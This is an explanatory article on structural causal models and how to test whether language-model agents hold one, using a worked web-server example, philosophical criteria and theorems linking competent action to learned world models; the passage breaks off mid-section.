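# Causal models in language-model agents: what it means to hold one, and how to test for it

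## What is a causal model, and what can it answer that correlations cannot?

A causal model is a mathematical description of how the variables in a system produce one another's values. People build such models to predict what will happen when somebody changes the system, which they cannot in general do from records of its past behaviour. Research on artificial intelligence mostly uses the structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed from older ideas in econometrics, starting in the 1990s.

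Causal models matter to language-model agents because agents act. A language-model agent is a system in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions or tool calls and receives their results; it may also include memory, code and other components. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the common ReAct design, in which the model alternates between deliberation and actions that its environment executes. Suppose such an agent runs a web service and has to decide whether to switch on extra servers. In its logs, which are accurate, responses were slow more often when extra servers were running. The agent cannot determine from these logs alone whether leaving the extra servers off would make responses faster.

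### The parts of a structural causal model

Three yes-or-no variables describe each request to the service. Z = 1 means that traffic was heavy when the request arrived, X = 1 that extra servers were running, and Y = 1 that the response was slow. Traffic is heavy half the time. An existing rule switches on the extra servers mostly when traffic is heavy, and the service behaves like this:

| | Heavy traffic (Z = 1) | Light traffic (Z = 0) |
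|---|---|---|
| Chance that extra servers are running | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Chance of a slow response with extra servers | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Chance of a slow response without them | 0.7 | 0.2 |

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines a structural causal model (SCM) as having four parts: the variables to explain, noise variables that represent everything outside the model, an equation that gives each explained variable from its direct causes and its noise, and a probability distribution over the noise. For the web service, three ten-sided dice can represent the noise. Traffic is heavy if the traffic die shows 5 or less. Extra servers are running if the server die shows 8 or less in heavy traffic, or 2 or less in light traffic. The response die works the same way. In heavy traffic, the response is slow if that die shows 7 or less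 without extra servers, or 5 or less with them. One roll of the three dice determines the traffic, the servers and the response speed for one request.

Each equation is a mechanism, the rule that determines one variable from its direct causes. The model is useful for predicting the effects of changes because it assumes that a mechanism stays the same unless somebody intervenes on it. The causal graph leaves out the numbers and shows an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, with no cycles. Here the arrows are Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y. Traffic is a confounder of servers and slowness, meaning a common cause that would make them vary together even if neither affected the other. There are no other confounders because the dice are independent of one another. A hidden factor that affected both the server die and the response die would be another confounder.

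### Reading the logs and changing the system

Of the requests that arrived while extra servers were running, 80% came in heavy traffic, because that is when the rule switches the servers on. Their rate of slow responses, P(Y=1 | X=1), is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42. Of the requests that arrived without extra servers, only 20% came in heavy traffic, so their rate, P(Y=1 | X=0), is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.30. The extra servers look harmful, even though the table shows that they reduce slow responses in both heavy and light traffic.

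An intervention, written do(X = x), sets X to x from outside and so cuts X off from its usual causes. In the SCM this means deleting the equation for X, putting the constant x in its place, and leaving the other equations and all the dice alone. In the graph, the arrow Z → X disappears. The resulting probabilities follow from the truncated factorisation formula, which Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, use to define what makes a probabilistic network causal:

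$$P(v \mid do(x)) = \prod_{i:\, V_i \notin X} P(v_i \mid pa_i) \quad \text{if } v \text{ agrees with } x, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Here v is a full assignment of values to the variables, and pa_i stands for the values of the direct causes of variable V_i. Without an intervention, the probability of v is a product with one factor for every variable. The intervention strikes out the factors for the variables it sets. For the web service the full product is P(z) P(x | z) P(y | x, z). Striking out the middle factor and adding up over light and heavy traffic gives

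$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(z)\, P(y \mid x, z).$$

So P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30, and P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45. Keeping the extra servers on at all times cuts slow responses by a third compared with never using them. The only difference from the calculation based on the logs is that this one weights each traffic condition by how common it is overall, P(z), instead of by how common it was among requests with that server setting, P(z | x).

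Getting those two numbers took no experiment, only the logs, a record of traffic, and the assumption that traffic affects the servers and not the other way round. The result depends heavily on that assumption. The same logs could arise if the arrow pointed from X to Z instead, perhaps because a load balancer sends more users wherever there is spare capacity. In that case, the factor to remove is P(x), which leaves P(z | x) P(y | x, z), and the effect of the servers is exactly what the raw comparison suggested, 0.42 with them against 0.30 without. Extra servers would draw in enough traffic to make matters worse. Two engineers with the same logs but different graphs would make opposite decisions, and which decision is right depends on which graph is correct.

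Confounding can also make a treatment look better than it is. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a medical example in which 74% of patients who took a drug survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. If everyone took the drug, 25% would survive; if no one did, 40% would. The drug helps only patients with a natural resistance to the disease, and doctors prescribed it mostly to those patients because they were guided by a symptom associated with the resistance.

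### Would the servers have prevented this slow response?

A customer complains about one slow response, which came in heavy traffic with no extra servers running. Whether extra servers would have prevented it is a counterfactual question, which means it is about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Knowing that extra servers lower the rate of slow responses in heavy traffic from 0.7 to 0.5 is not enough to answer it, because those rates describe many requests and the question is about one.

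A complete SCM does give the chance that extra servers would have prevented the slow response. We keep the dice rolls that fit what happened, change X, and work out the response again with the same rolls. The response was slow without extra servers, so the response die showed 7 or less. With extra servers, the response would have been slow only on a 5 or less. The servers would have prevented the slow response on a 6 or a 7, which are two of the seven possible rolls, so the chance is 2/7.

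That answer depends on a detail nobody could have checked. If we change one line of the model so that, in heavy traffic with extra servers, the response is slow on a 6 or more, it is still slow half the time.

| Response die, heavy traffic | 1–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra servers, either model | slow | slow | fast |
| Extra servers, original model | slow | fast | fast |
| Extra servers, altered model | fast | slow | slow |

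The two models would produce the same logs and the same experimental results. But under the altered model, the extra servers would have rescued the request on any roll from 1 to 5, so the chance of rescue is 5/7. In this model, extra servers rescue half of all requests in heavy traffic and slow down another three in ten, perhaps because some requests take longer when work is spread over more machines.

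The interventional numbers are consistent with any answer from 2/7 to 5/7 and none outside that range. Let s be the share of heavy-traffic requests that are slow both with and without extra servers. Then extra servers turn a share of 0.7 − s from slow to fast. Since only half of requests are slow with extra servers, s is at most 0.5. It is at least 0.2, because the two slow shares, 0.7 and 0.5, add up to 1.2 and so must overlap by at least that much. The share turned from slow to fast is therefore between 0.2 and 0.5, and dividing by 0.7, the share that is slow without extra servers, gives the two limits. Tian and Pearl derived the general bounds in *Probabilities of Causation* (2000) and proved that no method can narrow them without further assumptions. If we assume that extra servers never turn a fast response into a slow one, the answer is exactly 2/7.

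Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held a defendant responsible when exposure to a hazard more than doubled the risk of harm. Their bounds justify this where there is no confounding, because a doubled risk means the probability that the exposure was necessary for the harm is at least one half. Going without extra servers multiplies the risk by only 1.4, and the range from 2/7 to 5/7 includes values on both sides of one half. An agent that tells the customer the lack of servers probably was, or probably was not, to blame is therefore claiming more than a trial of the servers could support.

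### Three levels of question

In *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a note for researchers whom he suspected of missing the distinction, Pearl sorts such questions into association, intervention and counterfactuals. For the web service they look like this:

| Level | Activity | Question | In symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Seeing | How often are responses slow when extra servers are running? | P(Y=1 \| X=1) |
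| Intervention | Doing | How often would they be slow if we kept extra servers on? | P(Y=1 \| do(X=1)) |
| Counterfactual | Imagining | Would this slow response have been fast with extra servers? | P(Y_{X=1}=0 \| X=0, Y=1, Z=1) |

The subscript in the bottom row marks the value Y would have had if X had been set to 1. The answers at each level determine the answers at the levels below. Someone who knows every counterfactual probability can compute the effect of every intervention, including the case of intervening on nothing, which gives the observational probabilities.

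The causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues concerns the opposite direction. A level collapses into a lower one, for a given SCM, if every other SCM over the same variables that agrees with it on all questions at the lower level also agrees with it on all questions at the higher level. The theorem states that, for almost every SCM, no level collapses. "Almost every" means that the exceptions form a set of measure zero, so an SCM drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being one.

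The qualification matters only at the top of the hierarchy, between counterfactuals and interventions. Intervention never collapses into association, because for any SCM there is another that produces the same observations but different effects, as the two directions of the arrow between traffic and servers did. Counterfactuals do sometimes collapse into interventions. If Y always copies X, an experiment on X settles what Y would have been. Such cases have measure zero among all possible SCMs, but people deliberately build machines that behave this way. An agent that works with software will meet many switches and settings that do exactly the same thing every time, and for these the theorem is less worrying than its wording suggests.

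Nor does the theorem rule out causal inference from observations, as Bareinboim and colleagues stress. It shows that data from a lower level leave some higher question open unless one adds assumptions. With the graph added, the logs were enough to compute the effect of the servers. (The claim that language models trained on text cannot reach the upper levels leans on this theorem, and is contested.)

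Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, proved that no amount of data can verify an assumption strong enough to justify inferring counterfactuals from experiments in general, even when the time order of the variables is known. Data can still refute some of these assumptions. For example, an experiment that showed more slow responses with extra servers than without would refute the assumption that extra servers never do harm. A favourable result would not prove that assumption, because the altered dice model produces the same result even though its extra servers slow three requests in ten.

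### Graphs that observation cannot tell apart

Much of the practical difficulty of finding causes arises because different causal graphs can fit observational data equally well. For example, in the chain A → B → C, A affects B and B affects C, while in the fork A ← B → C, B affects both A and C. The joint probability P(a, b, c) is P(a) P(b | a) P(c | b) for the chain and P(b) P(a | b) P(c | b) for the fork. But P(a) P(b | a) and P(b) P(a | b) both equal P(a, b), so any joint distribution the chain can produce, the fork can produce too, as Verma and Pearl (1990) pointed out in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*.

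Both graphs imply that A and C are independent once one knows B, and neither implies any other independence. Graphs that imply the same conditional independences are called Markov equivalent, and those independences cannot distinguish them. Verma and Pearl showed that two graphs are equivalent exactly when they link the same pairs of variables and have the same places where arrows from two unlinked variables meet at a third. The reversed chain A ← B ← C is therefore equivalent to the chain and the fork. The graph A → B ← C is not, because its A and C are independent at first and become dependent once one knows B. Observation can therefore determine the direction of some arrows. In the web service example, however, every pair of variables is linked, so reversing the arrow between traffic and servers changes nothing that an independence test could detect.

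If the variable with no cause is a fair coin toss and each of the others copies its cause nine times in ten, all three equivalent graphs produce identical data, in which A and B agree 90% of the time and A and C agree 82% of the time. Intervening to set A to 1 separates the chain from the fork.

| | P(C=1) under do(A=1) | P(A=1) under do(B=1) | P(C=1) under do(B=1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, A → B → C | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
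| Fork, A ← B → C | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Reversed chain, A ← B ← C | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

In the chain, setting A changes B, which changes C. In the fork and the reversed chain, setting A changes neither B nor C, because it cuts the only arrow connecting A to the other variables. An experimenter who sees no change in C therefore cannot tell the fork from the reversed chain. Setting B distinguishes all three graphs. *Adversarial Causal Intervention Falsification* (2026) analyzes the equivalent case for continuous variables and concludes that intervening on an endpoint generally distinguishes fewer graphs than intervening on the middle variable.

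Inferring a causal graph from independences can also go wrong when two causal paths cancel. Suppose heavy traffic slows responses directly but also speeds them up by triggering extra servers. If the two effects were equal in size, traffic would look irrelevant to response time. Squires and Uhler (2022) note in *Causal Structure Learning* that exact cancellation happens only for a measure-zero set of parameter values. In a small sample, though, a near cancellation can look like an exact one.

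### Setting a variable and shifting it

The operation do(X = x) is a hard intervention, which means the variable no longer depends on its causes. Many real interventions leave some of that dependence in place. Squires and Uhler give the example of a mouse whose expected weight is the average of its parents' weights. A genetic edit that guaranteed a weight of exactly 15 grams would be a hard intervention, because the parents' weights would no longer matter. With an edit that takes about ten grams off the offspring's weight, heavier parents still have heavier offspring on average. This second edit is one kind of soft intervention, the general term for any change to a mechanism.

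An experimental result means different things depending on whether the intervention was hard or a shift. In *CausaLab*, Yang and colleagues give agents a simulated laboratory in which a request to set a property to v replaces only the constant term in its equation. Suppose temperature equals 10 plus twice the radiation, and radiation is 4, so the temperature is 18. If an agent asks for 15, a hard intervention would produce 15, but in this laboratory the result is 15 + 8 = 23. The extra 8 is evidence of an arrow from radiation to temperature, but an agent that assumes the intervention was hard can't explain it. A shift also leaves confounding in place. Suppose an operator adds two servers to whatever number the existing rule provides. If traffic still drives the number of servers, busy hours will still have the most servers, and comparing hours within the new data will be as misleading as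 it was in the old logs. The useful comparison is between data from before and after the shift.

An agent's own behaviour is often a soft intervention too. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) treats an agent's policy as a new mechanism that replaces whatever used to determine the action. For example, a policy of adding servers whenever the queue grows long makes X depend on the queue, whereas do(X = 1) sets X to 1 regardless of anything else.

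*When Selection Meets Intervention* (2025) cites a proof that hard and soft interventions on the same variables distinguish the same graphs, as long as observational data are also available. The chain and the fork show why this is plausible. Adding a constant to A, like fixing its value, changes B and C in the chain but neither in the fork.

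## What would it mean for an agent to hold a causal model?

Suppose two agents each run a copy of the web service, and both say that adding servers reduces delay. One, the manual agent, is repeating a sentence from an operations manual. The other, the modelling agent, can also predict what will happen when engineers change the load balancer, which decides where to send users. Both are currently right, because keeping the extra servers on cuts the rate of slow responses from 0.45 to 0.30.

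The engineers now plan to install a load balancer that sends more users wherever there is spare capacity. Traffic will then be heavy 80% of the time with extra servers running and 20% of the time without them. The chances of a slow response in heavy traffic and in light traffic will not change. The arrow will then run from servers to traffic, the case in which extra servers raise the rate of slow responses from 0.30 to 0.42. Anyone with the causal model and a description of the load balancer can work this out in advance by replacing the mechanism for traffic and keeping the one for responses. The manual agent will still say that adding servers reduces delay.

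### Four things people might mean

Saying that an agent has a causal model can mean any of four things, each of which requires different evidence. The simplest is that the agent can state a correct model. A tester asks for the variables, the arrows and perhaps the numbers, and compares them with the true ones. An agent can pass by copying, and critics who call language models "causal parrots" argue that copying is all they do.

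People may instead mean that the agent behaves as an agent with the model would, including under held-out interventions, which are interventions it has not met before. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use the word "contain" in a behavioural sense. For them, an agent contains a world model if its choices alone are enough to work out, within some margin of error, how each action changes the environment. The agent's architecture and training make no difference. (They also prove that sufficiently competent agents must contain one.)

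Others look inside the network for parts that play the roles of the variables and mechanisms. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose network receives camera images. By the paper's definition, the network contains a model of the room if a simple function, such as a linear one, can read the robot's position on a floor plan from the network's internal activity. The function has to be simple because a complicated one could work out the position on its own. The model counts as learned only if no equally simple function could read the position straight from the images. This definition covers the state of the world and leaves the effects of actions to future work. To show that a network holds a causal model, researchers would also have to find parts that act as mechanisms, which is the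 aim of work on causal abstraction.

Finally, the agent system may include an explicit model, such as a graph, a simulator or a program, that it consults before acting. *Causal Reflection with Language Models* (Aryan and Liu) proposes an agent that keeps a formal causal model of its environment and revises it when predictions and outcomes differ. A language model then explains the results in ordinary language. The evidence that such an agent holds a causal model is the component itself and a record of when the agent used it.

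### What philosophers and psychologists require

The philosopher James Woodward treats causes as means of changing their effects. In Woodward (2007), *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, X causes Y if some intervention on X alone would change Y. The intervention may affect Y only through X. In a test of whether a barometer's needle causes storms, changing the air pressure to move the needle is not an intervention on the needle, because pressure affects storms by another route. X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if some intervention on X would change Y while other interventions hold the rest of the set fixed. Birth-control pills, for example, can cause thrombosis directly, but they also prevent pregnancy, which is another cause of thrombosis. If the two effects cancelled exactly, taking the pills would not change the overall risk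 of thrombosis, and only an experiment that held pregnancy fixed would reveal the direct effect.

Woodward doubts that most people have these definitions in mind, but thinks they often learn and reason as the definitions require. In one experiment he describes, Lagnado and Sloman told people that A causes B and B causes C. People who heard that somebody had prevented B thought A more likely to have happened than people who heard only that B had not happened. They were right, because preventing B does not affect A, whereas the absence of B is otherwise evidence against A. An agent could likewise reason correctly with a causal model it could not state.

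An account should also require the model's variables to correspond to things in the environment. Woodward suggests that apes do badly at some physical tasks because they have the wrong variables. In experiments that began with Wolfgang Köhler, apes trying to reach food by stacking boxes sometimes pulled out a box that was holding up another. Woodward argues that if an ape understands weight only as how hard a thing is to lift, it may never connect weight with support. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, requires stable "bridge principles" that connect an internal model to its target, and warns that understanding language and understanding the world need different ones. For the web service, an agent must be able to tell from the live system whether traffic is heavy, and must know which command switches on the servers.

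*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) goes further, arguing that a system can predict text without any such connection but needs interaction with the world to understand causes. This claim is too strong if it means that an agent must have performed the relevant interventions itself. Woodward points out that people also learn causes by watching and from instruction, and an engineer with the right causal graph could compute the effect of the extra servers from old logs.

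The mechanisms must also be separately changeable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates the point with two systems of equations that fit the same data. Let X be the number of users, Y the length of the queue and Z the delay, with U and V as noise. With numbers filled in, one system is

$$Y = 2X + U, \qquad Z = X + 3Y + V.$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives the other system:

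$$Y = 2X + U, \qquad Z = 7X + W, \quad \text{where } W = 3U + V.$$

Both systems give the same delay for any number of users and any noise. But if an engineer removes one request from the queue, the delay falls by 3 in the first system and stays the same in the second. An agent that had learned only the second system would predict delays perfectly until somebody interfered with the queue.

A third condition is that the agent correctly predicts the results of new interventions. Woodward quotes the psychologists Michael Tomasello and Josep Call, who imagine an ape that sees the wind shake a branch and fruit fall. If the ape understood that the branch's movement made the fruit fall, it could shake the branch itself or pull on a vine. Tomasello and Call think most primatologists would be astounded to see an ape do this. Woodward distinguishes a creature that connects only its own actions with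 their results from one that also recognises the connection when others act, and from one that recognises it in nature when nobody acts. An agent limited to its own actions might know that its command to add servers shortens the queue, but learn nothing from the log of a night when half the servers failed.

Gopnik, Glymour and colleagues (2004) propose in *A theory of causal learning in children* that young children build "causal maps". Just as an animal with a spatial map of a maze can find its way from a new starting point, a child with a causal map can produce an effect by an action they have never tried or seen. In one experiment, three- and four-year-olds watched an experimenter place a block, B, on a machine, and nothing happened. She replaced B with another block, A, and the machine lit up and played music. Then she put B back beside A, the machine kept playing, and she asked, "Can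 you make it stop?" The children had never seen anyone stop the machine by removing a block, but 75% of the time they removed only A. When B had also started the machine, they removed both blocks 50% of the time, more often than they removed either one alone.

Because these children had to act, the experiment is also relevant to a fourth condition, that the agent uses the model to choose its actions. An agent might correctly answer a question about the new load balancer and then add servers anyway because it was instructed to. Its answer would be evidence of a model, but the model would not have affected how it ran the service.

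The last condition is that the agent revises its model in light of new evidence. In another experiment that Gopnik and colleagues report, children saw blocks A and B start the machine together, and then saw A tried alone. If A failed, the children always said that B was a "blicket", the experimenters' name for a block that makes the machine go. If A succeeded, they said so only 31% of the time. The result changed what the children thought about B, even though B was not on the machine in the last trial. The Rescorla–Wagner rule, a standard rule for learning associations, predicts no such change because it updates only the blocks that are present. Similarly, an agent that sees traffic grow wherever there is spare capacity should revise its predictions about adding servers, even if nobody has yet added any under the new load balancer.

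Gopnik and colleagues give a behavioural account, claiming only that children's learning and inference match what causal graphs would produce. They deny that children have "little graphs in their heads" and leave open how the brain achieves this match.

### Which evidence supports which condition

None of the four kinds of evidence is enough for all five conditions.

| Evidence | Variables tied to the environment | Separate mechanisms | New interventions | Used in choosing actions | Revised on evidence |
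|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent states a correct model | No | In words only | No | No | No |
| It behaves as if it had the model | As far as the tests require | No | Yes, over the range tested | If the tests score actions | If the tests supply new evidence |
| Parts of its network match the model | Yes | If each part can change alone | If the mechanisms match the world | If altering a part alters the action | No |
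| It consults an explicit model | If the agent fills in the inputs correctly | For a causal graph, but not for every simulator | If the model is correct | If the agent follows the result | If something updates the model |

The behavioural row has a gap under "separate mechanisms" because an agent's choices can reveal what each action does to the environment as a whole without revealing which parts of the environment affect one another at a given moment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) shows this, and also notes that an agent can be competent without distinguishing between states that its goals never test.

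A correct explicit graph has the opposite weakness. It can fully satisfy the condition on mechanisms even if the agent gives it outdated inputs, such as yesterday's traffic figures, or ignores its output. Combining a behavioural test with an inspection of the model covers most of the table, provided the behavioural test includes actions and a chance to learn.

### Could a lookup table pass?

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block objects to judging minds by behaviour. He imagines programmers who list every conversation that two parties could type in an hour with one party's replies all sensible. Their machine searches the list for a conversation that matches everything typed so far and prints the next sentence. It would pass any one-hour test of conversation, but in Block's view it "has the intelligence of a toaster". A similar table could list the correct prediction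 for every possible intervention on the web service. It would pass every test with held-out interventions but contain nothing that resembled a mechanism.

Researchers disagree about whether a table of moves can have a model because they mean different things by "model". Li and colleagues think it unhelpful to say that such a table has a model of tic-tac-toe, however well it predicts the next board, so they look at internal activity. Under Richens and colleagues' definition, a table that achieved enough goals would contain a world model, because someone could work out from its choices how the environment works.

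One reply is to test generalisation by choosing interventions at random after training ends. An agent that is right about 95% of all possible interventions has only a 0.6% chance of getting 100 random ones all right. Such a test can detect a table with many missing entries, but not Block's table, which has none missing.

Another reply is that a complete table would be too large. Suppose the service has 20 yes-or-no components besides response speed, and engineers can leave each one alone, force it on or force it off. The table then needs 3²⁰ entries, or about 3.5 billion, even if each holds only the chance of a slow response. If no variable has more than three direct causes, a causal graph needs at most eight probabilities for each of the 21 variables, or 168 in all. Changing the load balancer alters at most eight of these probabilities. In the table, it could alter every entry where engineers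 leave the traffic alone, which is more than a billion entries.

Many language models have more than 3.5 billion parameters, so size alone does not rule out a table for 20 components. For 40 components, the table would need about 12 quintillion entries, while the graph would need at most 328 probabilities. A table that also correctly accounted for new evidence would have to be even larger, because it would need separate entries for every history the agent might see.

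Block anticipated the objection that his machine would be too big. He estimated that it would need about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe, but replied that it only had to be logically possible. That is a fair reply to anyone who defines intelligence as the capacity to pass a test, and it also defeats the claim that holding a causal model just means passing tests on new interventions. But an engineer who wants to know whether a real agent has a causal model can ignore machines that could not exist, so success on a large enough range of new interventions is good evidence that the agent has something better than a lookup table.

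In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes the view that a compact, efficient program could pass for human only if it contained representations of abstract concepts and capacities for reasoning. He finds the view interesting but does not endorse it as a test of sentience. For causal models, compactness rules out the full table but doesn't show that the mechanisms are separate, because the equation Z = 7X + W is also compact. Freeborn treats understanding as a matter of degree. At the low end is pure memorising, and at the high end is a compact model of how a system's parts depend on one another, which predicts well across many conditions. He argues that deep learning systems usually fall in between, with many fragments that are each reliable only locally. Such an agent might correctly predict the effect of adding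 a load balancer but fail to predict the effect of opening extra supermarket checkouts, even if the two problems had the same graph and numbers.

### When the model is in a tool

The modelling agent's language model may get its predictions by calling a simulator of the service as a tool. Two of Block's examples count against crediting the language model with those predictions. A two-way radio gives sensible replies if an intelligent person is at the other end, but the radio only transmits them. Jones seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, but he is copying each one's moves against the other. A language model that passes a question to a simulator and reports the answer resembles Jones.

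An agent includes more than its language model, so if the simulator is one of its components, the agent can hold a causal model that the language model lacks. The simulator supplies the mechanisms and computes the predictions, but the language model must still work out which setting represents the new load balancer and act on the result. If it enters the wrong setting, the agent gets the wrong answer even if the simulator is perfect. If only engineers can edit the simulator, the agent cannot revise its causal model without them, whereas in Aryan and Liu's design the agent is responsible for revision.

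Two experiments would help separate what the language model contributes from what the simulator contributes. A tester could remove the simulator and ask the same questions, to see what the language model can predict alone, or substitute a simulator in which extra servers have the opposite effect. If the agent then reverses its actions, it is relying on the simulator. If its actions stay the same, it was consulting the simulator without using the results. The boundary between an agent and its tools is partly a matter of convention, as it is for people. Aaronson asks why a person working through an algorithm with pencil and paper should count as using human ability when a person using a computer does not. The boundary still matters in practice, because a company that moves the language model into another product without the simulator will get only what the language model can do by itself.

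### The two agents under the new load balancer

If holding a causal model meant being able to state one, we could not tell the two agents apart by the sentence they share. Asking for the full graph and the probabilities would identify the agent that relies on the manual only if the manual did not contain that information.

A behavioural test can distinguish them, but it needs more than one question. The modelling agent predicts that extra servers will do harm under the new load balancer, but so would an agent that had only learned the rule that new load balancers cause trouble. A tester could therefore describe a new load balancer with a weaker effect on traffic, so that traffic is heavy 60% of the time with extra servers and 40% without. The rate of slow responses is then 0.34 with extra servers and 0.40 without, so the extra servers still help. An agent that gets both cases right, and others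 on either side of the point where the effect reverses, is probably combining the mechanisms for traffic and responses.

Extra servers reduce delay however common heavy traffic is, as long as traffic does not depend on the servers. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, argues that explanations must rest on generalisations that are stable under certain changes. The manual's sentence is stable under some changes but not others, and the manual agent cannot tell which.

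Researchers can't tell from either agent's answers what is inside its network. Both networks may well have internal activity that tracks traffic, since both agents read the logs. Researchers would have to alter that activity in the modelling agent and check whether its predictions of delay shifted by the right amount.

Looking for an explicit model could give the wrong verdict. If the modelling agent does the calculation within its network, there is no graph or program to find, even though its predictions are correct. The manual agent, by contrast, consults an explicit document. If that manual contained the full graph and table, and the agent could replace the mechanism for traffic and recalculate, it too could predict the effect of the new load balancer, and having learned everything from a manual would not count against it.

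## Does competent action prove that an agent has learned a causal model?

Under its original load balancer, the web service has the fewest slow responses when the extra servers are always on, because they help in both heavy and light traffic. The manual agent always keeps them on, so it does the job as well as any agent could, even though it has no model of the service. Doing one task well in one environment therefore proves very little about what an agent has learned. But several theorems proved since 2024 show that if an agent is competent across a wide enough range of situations, an observer can infer from its choices how its environment works. The theorems differ in the range of competence they require and in how much of a causal model an observer can recover.

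The good regulator theorem of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970) shows that, under several strong assumptions, a controller that makes its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state of the system in a fixed way, without randomness. The theorem counts any such fixed rule as a model, even "always on", which gives the same response to every state. Richens and colleagues point out that this result is much weaker than the claim people often cite it to prove, that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it.

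### Acting well after interventions

Richens and Everitt asked what an agent must know to keep acting well after somebody intervenes on its environment. Their agent makes a single decision, perhaps after observing some of the variables, and receives a score that depends on the decision and the environment. They assume that the decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that influence the score, which is true of a forecast or a diagnosis but not of most control tasks. They also assume that the best decision depends on the environment, because otherwise an agent could ignore the environment, as the manual agent does.

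The interventions include any change to a variable that depends only on its own value, such as fixing or shifting it, and random mixtures of such changes. The agent knows which intervention has occurred but cannot practise in the changed environment before it decides. If it makes the best decision under every such intervention, its decisions are enough to recover the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences the score, including variables the agent never observes. This holds for all environments except a set of measure zero. One exception is an environment where a variable changes how widely the score varies but not its average, so the variable never affects which decision is best.

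The proof looks for the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a monitoring agent has to guess whether the extra servers are running, and scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. It can see neither the servers nor the traffic, and its guess affects nothing. We know the scoring rule but not how the service works. Engineers make traffic heavy and tell the agent, which guesses that the servers are on. They then announce that with probability q they will also switch the servers off. If p is the chance that the servers are on in heavy traffic when nobody touches them, the chance that they are on is now (1 − q)p. The agent should change its guess to "off" when

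$$(1-q)\,p = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

If it does so at q = 0.375, then p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8, the correct figure for the web service.

The engineers next reduce traffic to a light level, and the agent guesses "off". This time they announce a probability q of switching the servers on, so the agent should change its guess when q + (1 − q)p = 1/2. It again changes its guess at q = 0.375, which now means p = 0.2. Changing the traffic has changed the chance that the servers are on, so traffic affects the servers. The servers cannot also affect traffic, because the graph has no cycles.

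Finally, the engineers leave the traffic alone. Even the slightest chance that they will switch the servers on or off now decides the agent's guess, so without that switching the servers must be on half the time. If t is the chance of heavy traffic, then 0.8t + 0.2(1 − t) = 0.5, which gives t = 0.5. We have worked out how common heavy traffic is using only the agent's guesses about the servers, even though the agent cannot see traffic.

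The full proof works backwards in the same way, from the variables that directly affect the score to their causes, then to the causes of those causes. It reveals nothing about variables that don't affect the score. For example, the monitoring agent doesn't make guesses about slow responses, so it could guess perfectly without knowing what the extra servers are for.

Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt also prove a version of their result for agents with some regret, meaning that their expected score falls short of the best possible one. If the monitoring agent's regret can be as high as 0.05, it might change its guess anywhere between q = 0.34 and q = 0.41, and our estimate of p could fall anywhere between 0.76 and 0.84. When the regret is small, the error in such estimates grows in proportion to it. Weak arrows can go undetected. If heavy traffic raised the chance that the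 servers were on only from 0.80 to 0.82, this agent's guesses might not reveal any effect.

The converse has also been proved. Anyone with an approximately correct causal model can use it to find low-regret decisions under any soft intervention, for any scoring rule that depends on the model's variables. Acting well under all these interventions therefore requires exactly the information that a causal model contains.

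An agent therefore cannot learn to act this well from data that leave the causal graph undetermined. The web service's old logs fit an arrow from traffic to servers and an arrow from servers to traffic equally well. An agent trained only on those logs could not work out the effect of an intervention on traffic, however much data it had. It would need experiments, further assumptions, or a description of the system from someone who knew how it worked.

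The theorem's main weakness is that it applies only to agents that act well under interventions on every relevant variable, alone and in combination. It also excludes agents that change their environment in ways that affect their score, such as one that runs the web service. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such agents, since they excluded them mainly to simplify the proofs.

### Achieving many different goals

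In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour does not require an internal model, because an agent can observe the world directly. Richens and colleagues tested this idea on agents whose actions affect their environment. They varied the goals and kept the environment the same.

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees the current one. Each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities, and every state is reachable from every other. A goal is either a sequence of steps or a choice between several sequences. A step might be reaching a certain state or getting a certain result from the next action. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The failure rate δ compares the agent with the best possible one, so an agent with δ = 0.2 achieves every goal at least 80% as often as the best agent would.

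Suppose we want to know how often restarting a frozen server works. We give the agent an either-or goal: press button A and have at most r of the next ten restarts work, or press button B and have more than r work. It must choose a button before trying any restarts. If restarts work 70% of the time, the chance that six or fewer work is 0.35, and the chance that seven or fewer work is 0.62. The best agent therefore presses B when r is 6 and A when r is 7. From that switch, an observer can infer that restarts work between about 65% and 74% of the time.

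Repeating this for every action and pair of states gives the environment's transition probabilities. If P is a true probability and P̂ is the estimate from an agent that can achieve goals of depth n, then

$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

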